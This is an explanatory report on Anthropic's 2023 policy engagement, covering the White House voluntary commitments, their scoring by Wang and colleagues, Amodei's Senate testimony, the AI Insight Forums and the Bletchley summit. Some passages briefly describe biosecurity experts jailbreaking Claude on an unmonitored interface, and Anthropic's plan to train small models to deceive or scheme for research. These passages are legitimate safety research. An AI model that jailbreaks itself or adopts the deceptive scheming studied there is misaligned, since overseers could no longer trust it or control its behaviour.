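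Some of the eight commitments are easy to check, such as whether a company offers bounties. Others are so broad that almost any large company could claim to be keeping them. None requires a company to hold back a model that does badly in testing, or to let a government examine it before release. The companies choose their own independent experts, and the White House created no body to monitor compliance.

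Some of the pledges were limited in ways that suited particular signatories. The security pledge covers only unreleased model weights, so Meta could keep publishing its Llama weights. The watermarking pledge excludes text, so it did not apply to Claude, which produced only text.

The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. The White House called them a first step towards binding obligations. Paul Scharre of CNAS welcomed the pledges in the think tank's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), but wrote that they had to lead to binding rules.

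### Which models the pledges covered

The promises about particular models did not apply to any model on the market in July 2023, because the scope clause limited them to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The clause listed GPT-4, Claude 2, Google's PaLM 2, Amazon's Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, told clients that the commitments would apply only to the next generation of models.

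The clause helped Anthropic's standing by listing Claude 2 beside GPT-4 in an official document. Meta, Microsoft and Inflection signed the same text but had no model on the list. The clause also meant that the pledges did not require Anthropic to red-team Claude 2, which it had released ten days earlier, or to report on it publicly.

The limit applied to red-teaming, model weight security, bounties, watermarking and public reports. The pledges to share information, research societal risks and help address society's greatest challenges do not mention particular models, so they took effect immediately.

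The July text did not define "overall more powerful". Anthropic could have released a new Claude that beat Claude 2 but fell short of GPT-4 without triggering any of the model-specific promises. The clause also left open whether "current" meant July 2023 or the date of each later release. If it meant July 2023, the pledges would cover more and more models as the technology improved. If it meant the date of each release, they would cover only models that took the lead, and a company could avoid them by remaining in second place.

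The White House's September text, *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), applied to any model more powerful than its maker's previous best, rather than only to models beyond the industry frontier. A new Claude model that improved on its predecessors would therefore be covered even if it fell short of GPT-4. Under the July wording, most of the new signatories would have had to do very little, because they were unlikely to surpass GPT-4.

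The September text was looser in other ways. Companies would share information and red-team their models only in ways consistent with privacy laws, regulations and their contracts, and would consider the listed dangers only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". It is unclear whether the seven original companies accepted the wider scope, because the White House issued the new text for the second group. Wang and colleagues described the new text as a change to the commitments and judged every company by its flagship model.

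### Testing Claude for biological risk

Anthropic's study of biological risk is an early example of the kind of testing the red-teaming pledge could involve. Over six months, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts testing whether its model would provide harmful biological information, such as how to design or acquire a weapon.

The experts and Anthropic's staff first defined the threat by considering which information is dangerous, how someone would combine it to cause harm, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would have to be. A single alarming answer proves little, because an attacker usually needs many correct pieces of information. The experts then learned to converse with the model and to jailbreak it, or get it to ignore its safeguards. They used a separate, secure interface without the monitoring and enforcement tools of Anthropic's public products,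 so they could get closer to what the model was capable of. The project also produced quantitative tests of the model's abilities, and Anthropic wanted to be able to repeat such tests on later models.

Anthropic reported that models of the time could sometimes produce accurate, detailed and useful knowledge at an expert's level. They did so infrequently in most of the areas it studied but more often in others, and larger models appeared more capable. The company concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could help that person do some things they couldn't do alone. It thought both effects were probably small in 2023 but might become a real danger within two or three years.

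Changes in training made the model better at distinguishing harmful from harmless uses of biology, and automatic filters made it harder to collect a whole chain of dangerous information. Anthropic said it was already using such measures in its public model.

Outsiders could not check these findings. Anthropic withheld the details as too sensitive, which is reasonable for weapons research, but it also did not publish the number of experts or any test scores. The 150 hours average about six hours a week. The study did not measure how much the model helped compared with a search engine, which Anthropic listed as future work.

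Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* describes small controlled studies that the company ran later. In one, novices who used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, did somewhat better on a weapons-related task than novices without a model. Even the best plan by someone with access to the model contained mistakes that would have made it fail. The 2023 forecast was partly right by then, because the model's help had become measurable.

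The 2023 study fits the wording of the pledge well, because Anthropic brought in outside specialists on one of the dangers listed. But it covered only that danger, and the pledge cannot have prompted it. The work began around January, six months before late July and well before the White House meeting in May, so Anthropic was already doing what it promised to do.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI met the information-sharing pledge through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit they founded later in July 2023. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. Members use the Forum to exchange information about risks, and it publishes technical reports, partly to help companies carry out voluntary commitments.

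The Forum closely matches the pledge's call for a body that could develop shared standards and pass on news of emerging dangers. The pledge also called for companies to work with governments, civil society and academics "as appropriate", which an association of developers does less well. According to Anthropic, the Forum announced plans in 2026 to share information with a wider range of outside organisations.

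It is hard to tell how well the Forum works. It publishes reports, but only its members know whether one company has warned another about a dangerous capability, or how quickly. Wang and colleagues gave companies credit for sharing risk information largely because the companies belonged to the Forum.

### How Wang and colleagues scored the companies

The fullest assessment of the pledges appeared in August 2025. Wang and colleagues, of Brown, Harvard and Stanford, used phrases from the text to divide the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators, then scored all 16 signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own public documents, up to 31 December 2024, gave enough evidence that it had met the indicator. Press reports and leaks did not count.

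The researchers began with each company's main policies and model reports, then used an AI search service to find more documents. Two of them scored every indicator independently and agreed in 363 cases, or about 76 per cent. The whole team discussed the rest.

The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 25 indicators out of 30, or 83.3 per cent, and Anthropic came second with 24, or 80 per cent. Google scored 76.7 per cent, Microsoft 73.3 per cent, and Amazon and Meta 66.7 per cent each. These six companies made up the Frontier Model Forum. Apple came last with 13.3 per cent, but it had signed only about five months before the cut-off.

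Of the eight pledges, the companies scored lowest on protecting model weights. The paper's summary gives an average of 17 per cent, with 11 of the 16 companies scoring zero. Its detailed table gives 23 per cent, because it gives Palantir full marks, while the summary gives it zero. The table below uses the detailed scores.

| Pledge | Indicators Anthropic met | Anthropic's score | Average of the 16 companies |
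|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | 3 of 3 | 100% | 35% |
| Information sharing | 4 of 4 | 100% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 2 of 3 | 67% | 23% |
| Encouraging outside reports | 2 of 2 | 100% | 34% |
| Watermarking | 4 of 4 | 100% | 92% |
| Public reporting | 7 of 7 | 100% | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 2 of 4 | 50% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 0 of 3 | 0% | 35% |

Anthropic was the only company with full marks for public reporting, which it earned for the documents it published alongside its Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 models. These included benchmark results, intended uses and red-teaming results. Only Anthropic and OpenAI got the point for sharing information with government, because of their testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute. For external red-teaming, the researchers cited Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts and its part in the DEF CON exercise.

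Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its safety rules, mentioned a programme against insider threats and other security measures for model weights. Anthropic missed the third point because the policy did not specifically state that the company restricted access to the weights.

The researchers gave Anthropic all four points for watermarking by default because Claude did not produce images or audio, so the score does not show that Anthropic kept that pledge. Excluding watermarking, Anthropic met 20 of 26 indicators, or 77 per cent.

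The researchers also seem to have been generous in crediting Anthropic with red-teaming in every risk area on the White House list, since the evidence they cite mentions only national security, weapons of mass destruction, and trust and safety. They refused Amazon the same credit because they found no sign that it had tested for self-replication or the effects of tool use. Anthropic's case was stronger because it had published results on self-replication, which the researchers counted under public reporting, but the evidence they cite still doesn't cover every risk area.

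Anthropic did worst on the pledges that had least to do with catastrophic risk. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that it had empowered its trust and safety team, advanced privacy, or supported research on problems such as climate change or cancer. No company got the point for helping citizens understand AI. Wang and colleagues did not count Anthropic's courses on using Claude, because these were not aimed at students, workers or the wider public. They also did not count an exercise in which about 1,000 Americans helped draft principles for an AI system, because it did not teach citizens about the technology.

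### Broken promises and unproven ones

A low score in this study means the researchers did not find enough public evidence. Only the pledge on public reporting obliged companies to publish what they did, so a company could fulfil most of the others privately and still score zero. Companies had especially good reason to keep their weight security private, because a full description of the defences would help a thief. Some signatories also built few models of their own and had little to protect. Under the July scope clause, a company whose models never passed the frontier had no obligation to do what several of the indicators measured.

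The vague wording of some commitments adds to the problem. Anthropic (2024), a copy of the company's commitments page from November 2024, states that Anthropic did not train its generative models on users' prompts or the models' replies by default. That could count as advancing privacy, but Anthropic scored zero on that indicator. Meta got a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. The researchers who scored the companies question whether such general promises mean much.

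An earlier review reached a similar conclusion from a different kind of evidence. On the first anniversary of the pledges, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original companies what they had done, and all but Inflection replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the magazine found progress on red-teaming, watermarking and safety research but less on information sharing and outside reporting.

A high score shows that a company did something it had promised, but it might have done the same without promising. The study has no scores from before July 2023 and no comparison with companies that never signed. The July signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September group about 45 per cent, though both had more than 15 months to act. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pledges suited the first group's existing business practices better. All 16 companies reported their models' capabilities,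 which also helps them market the models.

Anthropic's history supports this explanation. It had let the Alignment Research Center test Claude by March 2023, and its biological study was well under way before the White House held its first meeting. There is good evidence that Anthropic did most of what it promised on testing and disclosure, but much less that the White House changed the company's behaviour. The pledges may have had more effect on companies that cared less about these subjects, but we cannot tell from this study. Wang and colleagues recommend that future signatories report their actions after six months, partly so that the public can see whether anything changed.

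### The commitments page and the pledges in 2026

Anthropic had partly done this in November 2024, when it published a web page on its voluntary commitments and how it was meeting them. Swift (2024) reported in *Anthropic publishes voluntary commitments hub in effort to spur standard-setting dialogue* that the page detailed 72 promises from the previous 16 months. Wang and colleagues recommended the approach to other companies, though they did not vouch for Anthropic's claims.

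In early March 2025 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, reported that the 2023 White House commitments had disappeared from Anthropic's website. The timing looked suspicious because Donald Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January and told federal agencies to promote AI "free from ideological bias", and the missing promises included research on bias and discrimination. However, Anthropic had left up separate Biden-era pledges on sexual abuse images. Jack Clark replied that the removal did not change anything of substance and that the company was working on a fix. "We continue to follow the White House Voluntary Commitments," he wrote, as quoted in People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025).

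Anthropic later restored the commitments to the page, and a copy from 28 August 2025 lists them fourth among eight sets of promises (Anthropic, 2025). The report of their removal was therefore accurate, but Anthropic had not abandoned them. Outsiders cannot tell whether the deletion was an accident, as Clark suggested.

The commitments were promises by the companies, so Trump's revocation of the executive order did not cancel them. In the July 2026 version of its page, Anthropic links its practices to later agreements, such as the commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit, but never to the 2023 White House pledges. The August 2025 version did not link practices to those pledges either, though it still listed them, so the lack of links is not a sign of withdrawal.

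Anthropic has continued these practices and expanded some of them. It still describes outside red-teaming, bug bounties and published reports on new models. It has also begun to act on the commitment to help address society's greatest challenges, on which it scored zero. It now has a $200 million partnership with the Gates Foundation for health, education and economic programmes, and has committed an initial $150 million to training 1,000 fellows and placing them with non-profits.

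Watermarking is now relevant to Anthropic because Claude can speak. The 2023 pledge may still not require Anthropic to watermark anything, since it exempts the default voices of AI assistants. Anthropic says it is preparing to comply with watermarking laws.

By their own terms, the commitments end when regulation covers substantially the same issues. California has partly done this with SB 53, a frontier AI law that applies to Anthropic. The company's compliance framework for the law covers risk testing and the protection of model weights, but not matters such as research on bias. The 2023 text also leaves open whether a state law is enough to replace a promise to the White House. The most reasonable reading is that the pledges still stand but nobody in government is using them.

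In August 2026 Anthropic and other leading AI companies went back to the White House and agreed to a new voluntary framework that lets the government review frontier models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the administration has not published the framework. The 2023 pledges did not provide for government review, but they were public, so anyone could compare them with what the companies did.

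## The Senate hearing and the AI Insight Forums

On 25 July 2023, four days after Anthropic made its voluntary commitments at the White House, Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that private action was not enough. He testified under oath alongside two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley. The hearing was public, and the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024) gives the full transcript. The AI Insight Forums began seven weeks later behind closed doors, and much less is known about them.

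### Amodei's three kinds of risk

Amodei began with the speed of AI progress. In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he estimated the power of an AI system by multiplying the number of chips used to train it, their speed and the efficiency of the training methods. He thought the number of chips was growing by a factor of two to five each year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Together, these figures imply that power was growing by a factor of about 6 to 20 each year. He concluded that Congress should write rules for the systems that would exist in two or three years, which might be radically different from those of 2023.

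Amodei sorted the risks by when he expected them. The short-term risks, already present or imminent, included bias, factual errors, propaganda and loss of privacy. In the medium term, two to three years away, AI might become good enough at science and engineering for people to use it to cause large-scale destruction, especially through biology. The long-term risks came from systems that act on their own, and at the extreme included a threat to humanity as a whole. Amodei thought these were at least potentially real but too abstract to make policy for directly, and that dealing with nearer dangers would be good practice for handling them. He therefore asked the senators to concentrate on the medium term.

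Amodei's main example was biological weapons. Some steps in making one require expertise that people can't get from Google or a textbook, and this helps keep the public safe. Anthropic's six-month study with biosecurity experts found that the models of the time could fill in some of these steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Extrapolating from this, Amodei saw a "substantial risk" that in two to three years models without proper safeguards would fill in all of them. Near the end of the hearing, he gave the dates as "2025, 2026, maybe even some chance of 2024".

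### His recommendations and the senators' questions

Amodei made three recommendations:

1. The United States should secure the AI supply chain, from the machines that make chips to the finished models on companies' servers. Frontier developers, including Anthropic, should have to meet strict cybersecurity standards.
2. New and more powerful models should have to pass safety tests, as cars and aircraft do. Testing should take place at regular points during training as well as before release, and national security risks should come first.
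3. Congress should fund the science of testing, which was in its infancy. He suggested the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency, to oversee the work, and supported a proposed National AI Research Resource for researchers outside the companies.

The second recommendation went well beyond the White House commitments. In his written testimony, Amodei accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially and that this "may be a necessary outcome". He left that point out of his opening remarks.

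Richard Blumenthal, the Democrat who chaired the subcommittee, called the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable." He wanted a new regulatory agency, and Bengio and Russell agreed. Amodei did not mind whether Congress created one or gave existing agencies more power, as long as it acted quickly. He also supported recalling models that turned out to be dangerous after passing their tests, and requiring companies to report serious incidents.

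Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, was more interested in who controlled Anthropic. He cited press reports that Google had invested $300 million for at least 10 per cent of the company. Amodei said that this sounded broadly correct, that Google controlled no board seats, and that the relationship was mainly about computer hardware. As part of the investment, Anthropic had committed to spend money on cloud computing. Hawley then asked whether Google planned to build Claude into its search engine. Amodei said this was not happening then but would not speak for the future. Hawley replied that a company's idea of ethical behaviour would depend on who owned the technology, and Amodei's description of Claude's written principles did not really address that point.

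Amodei was more careful about open models, whose weights anyone can download. He said small and medium-sized ones were not seriously dangerous and even the largest released so far carried limited risks. But once a company releases a model's weights, it can no longer watch for misuse, change the model or cut off a user. He therefore thought continuing to release ever larger open models was "a very dangerous path".

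### The forecast and the models of 2025

The evidence from 2025 partly supports Amodei's forecast. In Anthropic's controlled studies, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave novices only limited help. In May 2025, 22 months after the hearing, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards than it had used for any earlier model, including more filtering of dangerous questions about weapons and better protection of the model's weights. Anthropic applied these safeguards because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 could substantially help someone with basic scientific training make such a weapon. It had not established that the model could do so.

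OpenAI took a similar precaution in July 2025, when it launched ChatGPT Agent, a system that carries out tasks online. Two competing companies had therefore begun treating the danger as a practical matter at about the time Amodei had predicted. This supports his timing, though both companies were judging their own products and neither had shown that its model could supply every missing step. Models have improved a lot since then, so the 2025 results are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 could do without safeguards.

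Amodei's forecast applied only if proper safeguards were not in place, so it is hard to test against events. If no attack happens, the safeguards may have worked, or the danger may have been smaller than he thought. Controlled studies that compare people with and without access to a model are a better test, but Anthropic had not run any when he testified.

### How the forums worked

Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary hearings were a poor fit for AI because they are built around senators' questions. He wanted experts to talk to one another while senators and their staff "just listen", VentureBeat quoted him as saying. He ran the AI Insight Forums with another Democrat, Martin Heinrich, and two Republicans, Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The four hoped to find enough agreement for the Senate's committees to write bipartisan laws.

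In May 2024, the four senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, published a guest list for all nine forums, and Anthropic appears on it twice.

| Date in 2023 | Subject | Guests | From Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 September | Opening forum | 22 | Jack Clark |
| 24 October | Innovation | 21 | |
| 1 November | Workforce | 15 | |
| 1 November | High-impact uses | 16 | |
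| 8 November | Elections and democracy | 18 | |
| 8 November | Privacy and liability | 16 | |
| 29 November | Transparency and copyright | 19 | |
| 6 December | Risk | 17 | Jared Kaplan |
| 6 December | National security | 21 | |

The Senate's list for the first forum has 31 names, but *Heinrich Convenes First Bipartisan Senate AI Insight Forum* (Office of Senator Martin Heinrich) and the press counted 22 guests. The counts differ because of the day's schedule. *Musk, Zuckerberg Lead Parade of Tech Titans to Senate AI Event* (Seddiq) reported that all 22 would attend the morning session and that deputies would replace some of the executives in the afternoon. Schumer had asked guests who were leaving early to send a high-ranking deputy, according to Axios (2023).

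The names fit this explanation. Nine organisations have an extra person on the list. Google, for example, has its president of global affairs as well as Sundar Pichai, and Meta has Nick Clegg as well as Mark Zuckerberg. Removing the nine extra people leaves 22, and using 22 for the first forum also brings the total for the series to 165, the number Fortune (2023) gave. That total counts some people twice, including Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who attended the first and last forums.

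### Clark at the first forum

Edgerton (2023) reported in *Bill Gates, CEOs of IBM and Palantir to Join Schumer's AI Forum* that Schumer's office had named Clark as a guest two weeks in advance. He attended with the heads of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, the other companies at the White House in May. Meta, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Hugging Face and Elon Musk's companies were also there, but Amazon and Inflection, which had signed the July commitments, were not. Clark was the co-founder who ran Anthropic's policy work, while every other technology company on the list sent its chief executive.

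More than 65 senators attended at least part of the day, according to *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* (Miller, 2023). Each guest had three minutes to speak on a subject of their choice. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) report in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* that, according to someone in the room, Musk and Schmidt raised the danger to human survival and Zuckerberg talked about open models. IBM's chief executive opposed licences for AI developers. There seemed to be broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. When Schumer asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, every guest raised a hand.

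Nobody has published what Clark said in his three minutes at the first forum in September. The Senate's list links to written statements from most guests at the later forums but from none at the first. Clark told Axios (2024) the following January, during another round of meetings with lawmakers, that Anthropic wanted to be "quite honest brokers" of information, but the public cannot judge his September remarks by that standard.

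### The objection to closed doors

Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, objected before the first forum that it would let technology companies lobby Congress "without anybody to push back against them". On the day, she complained that the press could not attend and that senators sat without asking questions. Fortune (2023) quoted her as saying the companies were getting "special treatment". She also called closed sessions for technology giants a "terrible precedent" for writing laws. Hawley stayed away from the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech".

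Schumer defended the format by saying that senators needed to hear from experts in a highly technical field. He compared it to how Congress prepared the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American chip factories. The organisers also argued that privacy encouraged frankness. After the first forum, Schumer said the guests had talked to each other "unvarnished", according to Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He and Heinrich promised a range of views.

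Warren was wrong that nobody would push back. The guests at the first forum included the heads of the AFL-CIO, America's main trade union federation, and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, as well as Deborah Raji, an independent AI researcher. But Miller estimated that technology companies and their leaders made up about 60 per cent of the guests. One of them, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, wrote beforehand that the guest list might not be the most representative. Later forums had a wider mix, except the one on national security, where technology and defence companies dominated.

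Her complaint about secrecy is stronger. Because the July hearing was public, anyone can read Hawley's questions about Google's stake and judge Amodei's answers. Clark faced no questions from Hawley, and most other senators in the room could not question him either. The organisers could have kept the conversation among experts and still published a transcript, though some guests might then have been less frank. Publishing written statements from the later forums, including Kaplan's, partly solved the problem.

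### Kaplan's written statement

Kaplan explained Anthropic's expectation of rapid progress by citing the tenfold annual growth in training computation that the company had reported in March. He saw plenty of room for growth because training a leading system still cost far less than the Hubble Space Telescope or the Large Hadron Collider. Excluding gains from better algorithms, Amodei's July figures for the number and speed of chips give growth of about 3 to 10 times a year, so the historical rate was at the top of his range.

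Kaplan warned that systems may be hard to control if they become nearly as intelligent and aware of their surroundings as their designers. He added that even controllable systems could disrupt employment, the economy and the balance of power between countries if they arrived quickly. He admitted that almost everyone who had claimed to be working on one of history's biggest developments had been wrong.

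Kaplan repeated Anthropic's founding argument that safety research needs frontier models, and described some of that research. In mechanistic interpretability, researchers try to reverse-engineer a model into steps that people can understand, so that they can one day inspect it as programmers review code. Kaplan thought this very difficult but possible. Anthropic also planned to deliberately train small models, too weak to do harm, to deceive or scheme. Researchers could then measure how this behaviour changed with model size and perhaps predict when it would become dangerous.

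The second project weakens the founding argument a little, because it starts with small models that an outside laboratory could also build. But the researchers would eventually have to check their predictions on a large model. Kaplan added that, besides doing research, a company had to learn how to put safety methods into products quickly, which a university laboratory would struggle to do.

The statement's main message for legislators was about the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which ties Anthropic's precautions to what its models can do. Kaplan called such policies "a valuable prototype and test case for potential downstream regulation". Companies would try the rules on themselves, learn which worked and share the evidence with lawmakers. He hoped other developers would adopt similar policies and compete on safety.

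Kaplan did not ask for any specific law, whereas in July Amodei had asked Congress to require tests and to stop companies from releasing models that failed them. Anthropic had not necessarily changed its mind, since Kaplan's statement was mostly an account of the company's research and policy. But a senator who read only that statement could reasonably have decided to wait for the results of the companies' own experiments.

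### The session on doomsday scenarios

At most six senators attended any of the eighth forum: the four hosts, Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla. Many congressional staff also attended. The 15 guests besides Kaplan and Russell included Bengio, OpenAI's head of preparedness, an investor from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI.

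Schumer opened by giving each of the 17 guests 30 seconds or less to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", the probabilities they gave to a catastrophic and a good outcome from artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people in every area. Bourgon gave a p(doom) in double digits but did not think an exact number was useful, because every likely number was unacceptably high. Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, put her p(doom) near her estimate for other hypothetical and unproven risks, such as physicists accidentally creating a black hole. Russell rejected the question, saying that the outcome depended on what people decided to do, so they should not try to predict it like the weather.

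Several guests answered zero. Russell told Miller that these guests "coincided almost perfectly with the people who have a financial interest in the matter", meaning people who worked for or invested in AI companies. He was surprised that the senators had invited people with a stake in denying extreme risk to discuss it.

Kaplan had such a stake, but his answer is not public. His written statement said that making AI safe might turn out to be easy but that it was crucial to prepare for less optimistic scenarios, which would fit poorly with a probability of zero. Russell was recalling an informal round of answers, with no published tally. He had also been a leading signatory of the March letter calling for a pause. People who doubt the danger may be more willing to work for AI companies, so the pattern he noticed would not prove that money had changed anyone's mind.

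The guests discussed whether companies exaggerated the danger to get rules that would keep out competitors. Attendees told Miller that the group quickly dismissed the idea. They spent the rest of the two-hour session on nearer harms, such as discrimination and disinformation, and on ways to reduce the risks. Russell complained that many guests had said there was no risk but none claimed to know how to control such a system.

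### The roadmap and what Congress did with it

In May 2024 the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published a 31-page policy roadmap that resulted from the forums. It listed suggestions for committees but included no bill. Its largest request was at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation outside defence.

The passages on risk come closest to what Anthropic had been asking for. Guests had proposed different ways of deciding which systems to regulate, including by the amount of training computation and by how people use a system. The senators preferred rules based on what a model can do, updated as the research improved, which is also the basic idea of the RSP. They asked committees to support better testing methods and to consider short-, medium- and long-term risks, the same three categories Amodei had used.

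The roadmap's position on pre-deployment testing was much more cautious than that of Amodei, who had asked for compulsory tests that a model must pass. The roadmap encouraged companies not to release systems that failed to meet industry standards, and asked committees to develop a framework for deciding "what circumstances would warrant a requirement" for evaluation before release.

The roadmap names Anthropic only in the guest lists and does not attribute ideas to particular guests, so it does not show how much Clark, Kaplan or Amodei influenced the senators. Some of the overlap between the roadmap and Anthropic's views certainly had other causes. The roadmap backed the National AI Research Resource, as Amodei had, but Heinrich had introduced a bill to create it in the same month as Amodei's testimony. According to the summary of the eighth forum, participants disagreed widely about catastrophic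 risk and generally agreed only on the need for more research and cooperation.

Critics thought the senators had done too little after so many meetings. Advocacy groups including the AI Now Institute, which had questioned the guest list before the first forum, argued in a "shadow report" that the roadmap favoured industry and put off enforceable rules.

The Congress that held the forums ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. The next Congress acted on one of the roadmap's narrower suggestions in May 2025 with the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. The act does not address testing frontier models. In August 2026, three years after Amodei asked Congress to make testing compulsory, the White House was still relying on a voluntary agreement with the companies to review their models.

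## The Bletchley summit and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

On 24 May 2023, twenty days after the White House meeting, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met Dario Amodei and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to their joint statement, *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (UK government, 2023), they discussed risks ranging from disinformation to existential threats, and how countries might work together on safety and regulation. The three executives agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government team with £100 million of initial funding. Sunak told them that Britain was well placed to lead the international discussion. In June he announced a summit, which took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November.

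The three laboratories were discussing extreme risks with the prime minister more than five months before most of the other guests arrived at Bletchley. The joint statement does not mention a summit, so it is not evidence that they suggested one.

### The subject and the guests

In *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government focused the summit on frontier AI and two of its dangers. One was misuse, such as using a model to help with a biological attack or a cyberattack, and the other was loss of control over advanced systems. The government left misinformation, bias and mass automation to existing international bodies and national policies, though it said it did not mean to play these problems down.

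This agenda suited Anthropic better than the White House's had in May. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September, addressed almost the same two dangers.

Matt Clifford, one of Sunak's two representatives for the summit, expected about 100 guests and "very tough decisions about invitations", UKTN (2023) reported. Many start-ups and investors wanted to come. Clifford said the companies there should be "those building the most powerful models" because the summit was about frontier risk, and he denied helping the technology giants shut out competitors. Tech Monitor, which quoted him, expected the discussion to cover models due in 2024, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude 3.

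The final list was broader than Clifford's rule allowed. It included Sony, the security company Darktrace and the defence start-up Helsing, none of which was building a rival to GPT-4. *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the official list of attendees, has 40 companies and related bodies, 46 academic and civil society organisations, 27 foreign governments and seven multilateral organisations. Half of the 40 had their headquarters in the United States, according to UKTN's *US firms dominate AI Safety Summit attendees* (2023).

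The focus on the frontier did more to decide which companies joined the smaller discussions:

| Occasion in 2023 | Companies taking part |
|---|---|
| 24 May, meeting with Sunak | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Late October, publication of safety policies | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI |
| 1–2 November, whole summit | 40 companies and related bodies |
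| 2 November, session on testing | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI |

Only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI took part in all four, and Anthropic was the smallest of them. The capability of its models is the best explanation for its inclusion, as with the White House meeting, and this time an organiser had said publicly that capability was the criterion.

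### The "missed opportunity" letter

On 30 October more than 100 organisations told Sunak in an open letter that the summit was a "missed opportunity". The Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's federation of trade unions, organised the letter with two campaign groups, Connected by Data and the Open Rights Group. They complained that the summit had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, according to Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023). Amnesty International, Mozilla and the civil liberties group Liberty also signed.

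The signatories' central criticism, quoted by UNI Global Union, an international federation of unions, was that the summit was a closed-door event too concerned with remote risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wrote that AI was already harming millions of people. Kate Bell of the TUC said in the Open Rights Group's *Letter to Rishi Sunak* that AI was already influencing how employers hired people and whom they fired.

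Sunak had defended the focus on extreme risks in a speech four days earlier. Computer Weekly reported him saying that people did not need to lose sleep over existential risk yet, but the consequences would be "incredibly serious" if it became real. He wanted governments to agree on a first international statement about these risks. The government had already described its plans for giving people a voice in the weeks before the summit. It held a ministerial round table with civil society groups, online question sessions and four events with partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute.

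The signatories were right about the unions, since the attendee list includes none. Their complaint about civil society as a whole is weaker, because the list does include the Mozilla Foundation, as well as the Ada Lovelace Institute, the AI Now Institute and the Algorithmic Justice League, which all work on present harms. But the session on testing was where participants discussed what the companies would do, and its official statement names only governments and companies as taking part.

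### The companies' safety policies

In September Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, asked leading developers to publish their safety policies before the summit. Six of them did so on 27 October, and Inflection followed within days. *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (UK government, 2023) lists the nine areas the government asked about. The White House commitments of July had already covered several of these, including red-teaming, the security of model weights and labels for AI-generated material. Also on 27 October, the government published a guide to good practice in the nine areas. Its press release, *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies* (UK government), says companies did not have to follow the guide.

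The most important addition to the July list was "responsible capability scaling". Under it, a company would set out in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and how dangerous a model would have to be before the company slowed down or paused.

Anthropic had published such a plan on 19 September. In *Responsible Capability Scaling* (Anthropic), its answer to the government on this point, the company said it was "heartened" by the British position and wanted all frontier developers to adopt similar policies. It is hard to tell who influenced whom. Anthropic (2023) credited the idea behind the RSP to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, the team at the Alignment Research Center that had tested an early Claude. It also mentioned policy proposals then emerging in Britain, the EU and the United States.

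In *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice*, 15 researchers, including Ó hÉigeartaigh and Lannquist, compared the answers from six of the companies with the government's guide. They gave each company up to two points for each of 42 practices. Anthropic came first with 82 per cent, followed by Google DeepMind and Microsoft with 75 each, OpenAI with 74, Amazon with 58 and Meta with 48. Anthropic led largely because it was the only company that had already published a scaling policy. OpenAI and Google DeepMind were still writing theirs, and Microsoft referred to OpenAI's. Most of the points Anthropic lost were for training data, apparently because it thought the government was asking only about data from users.

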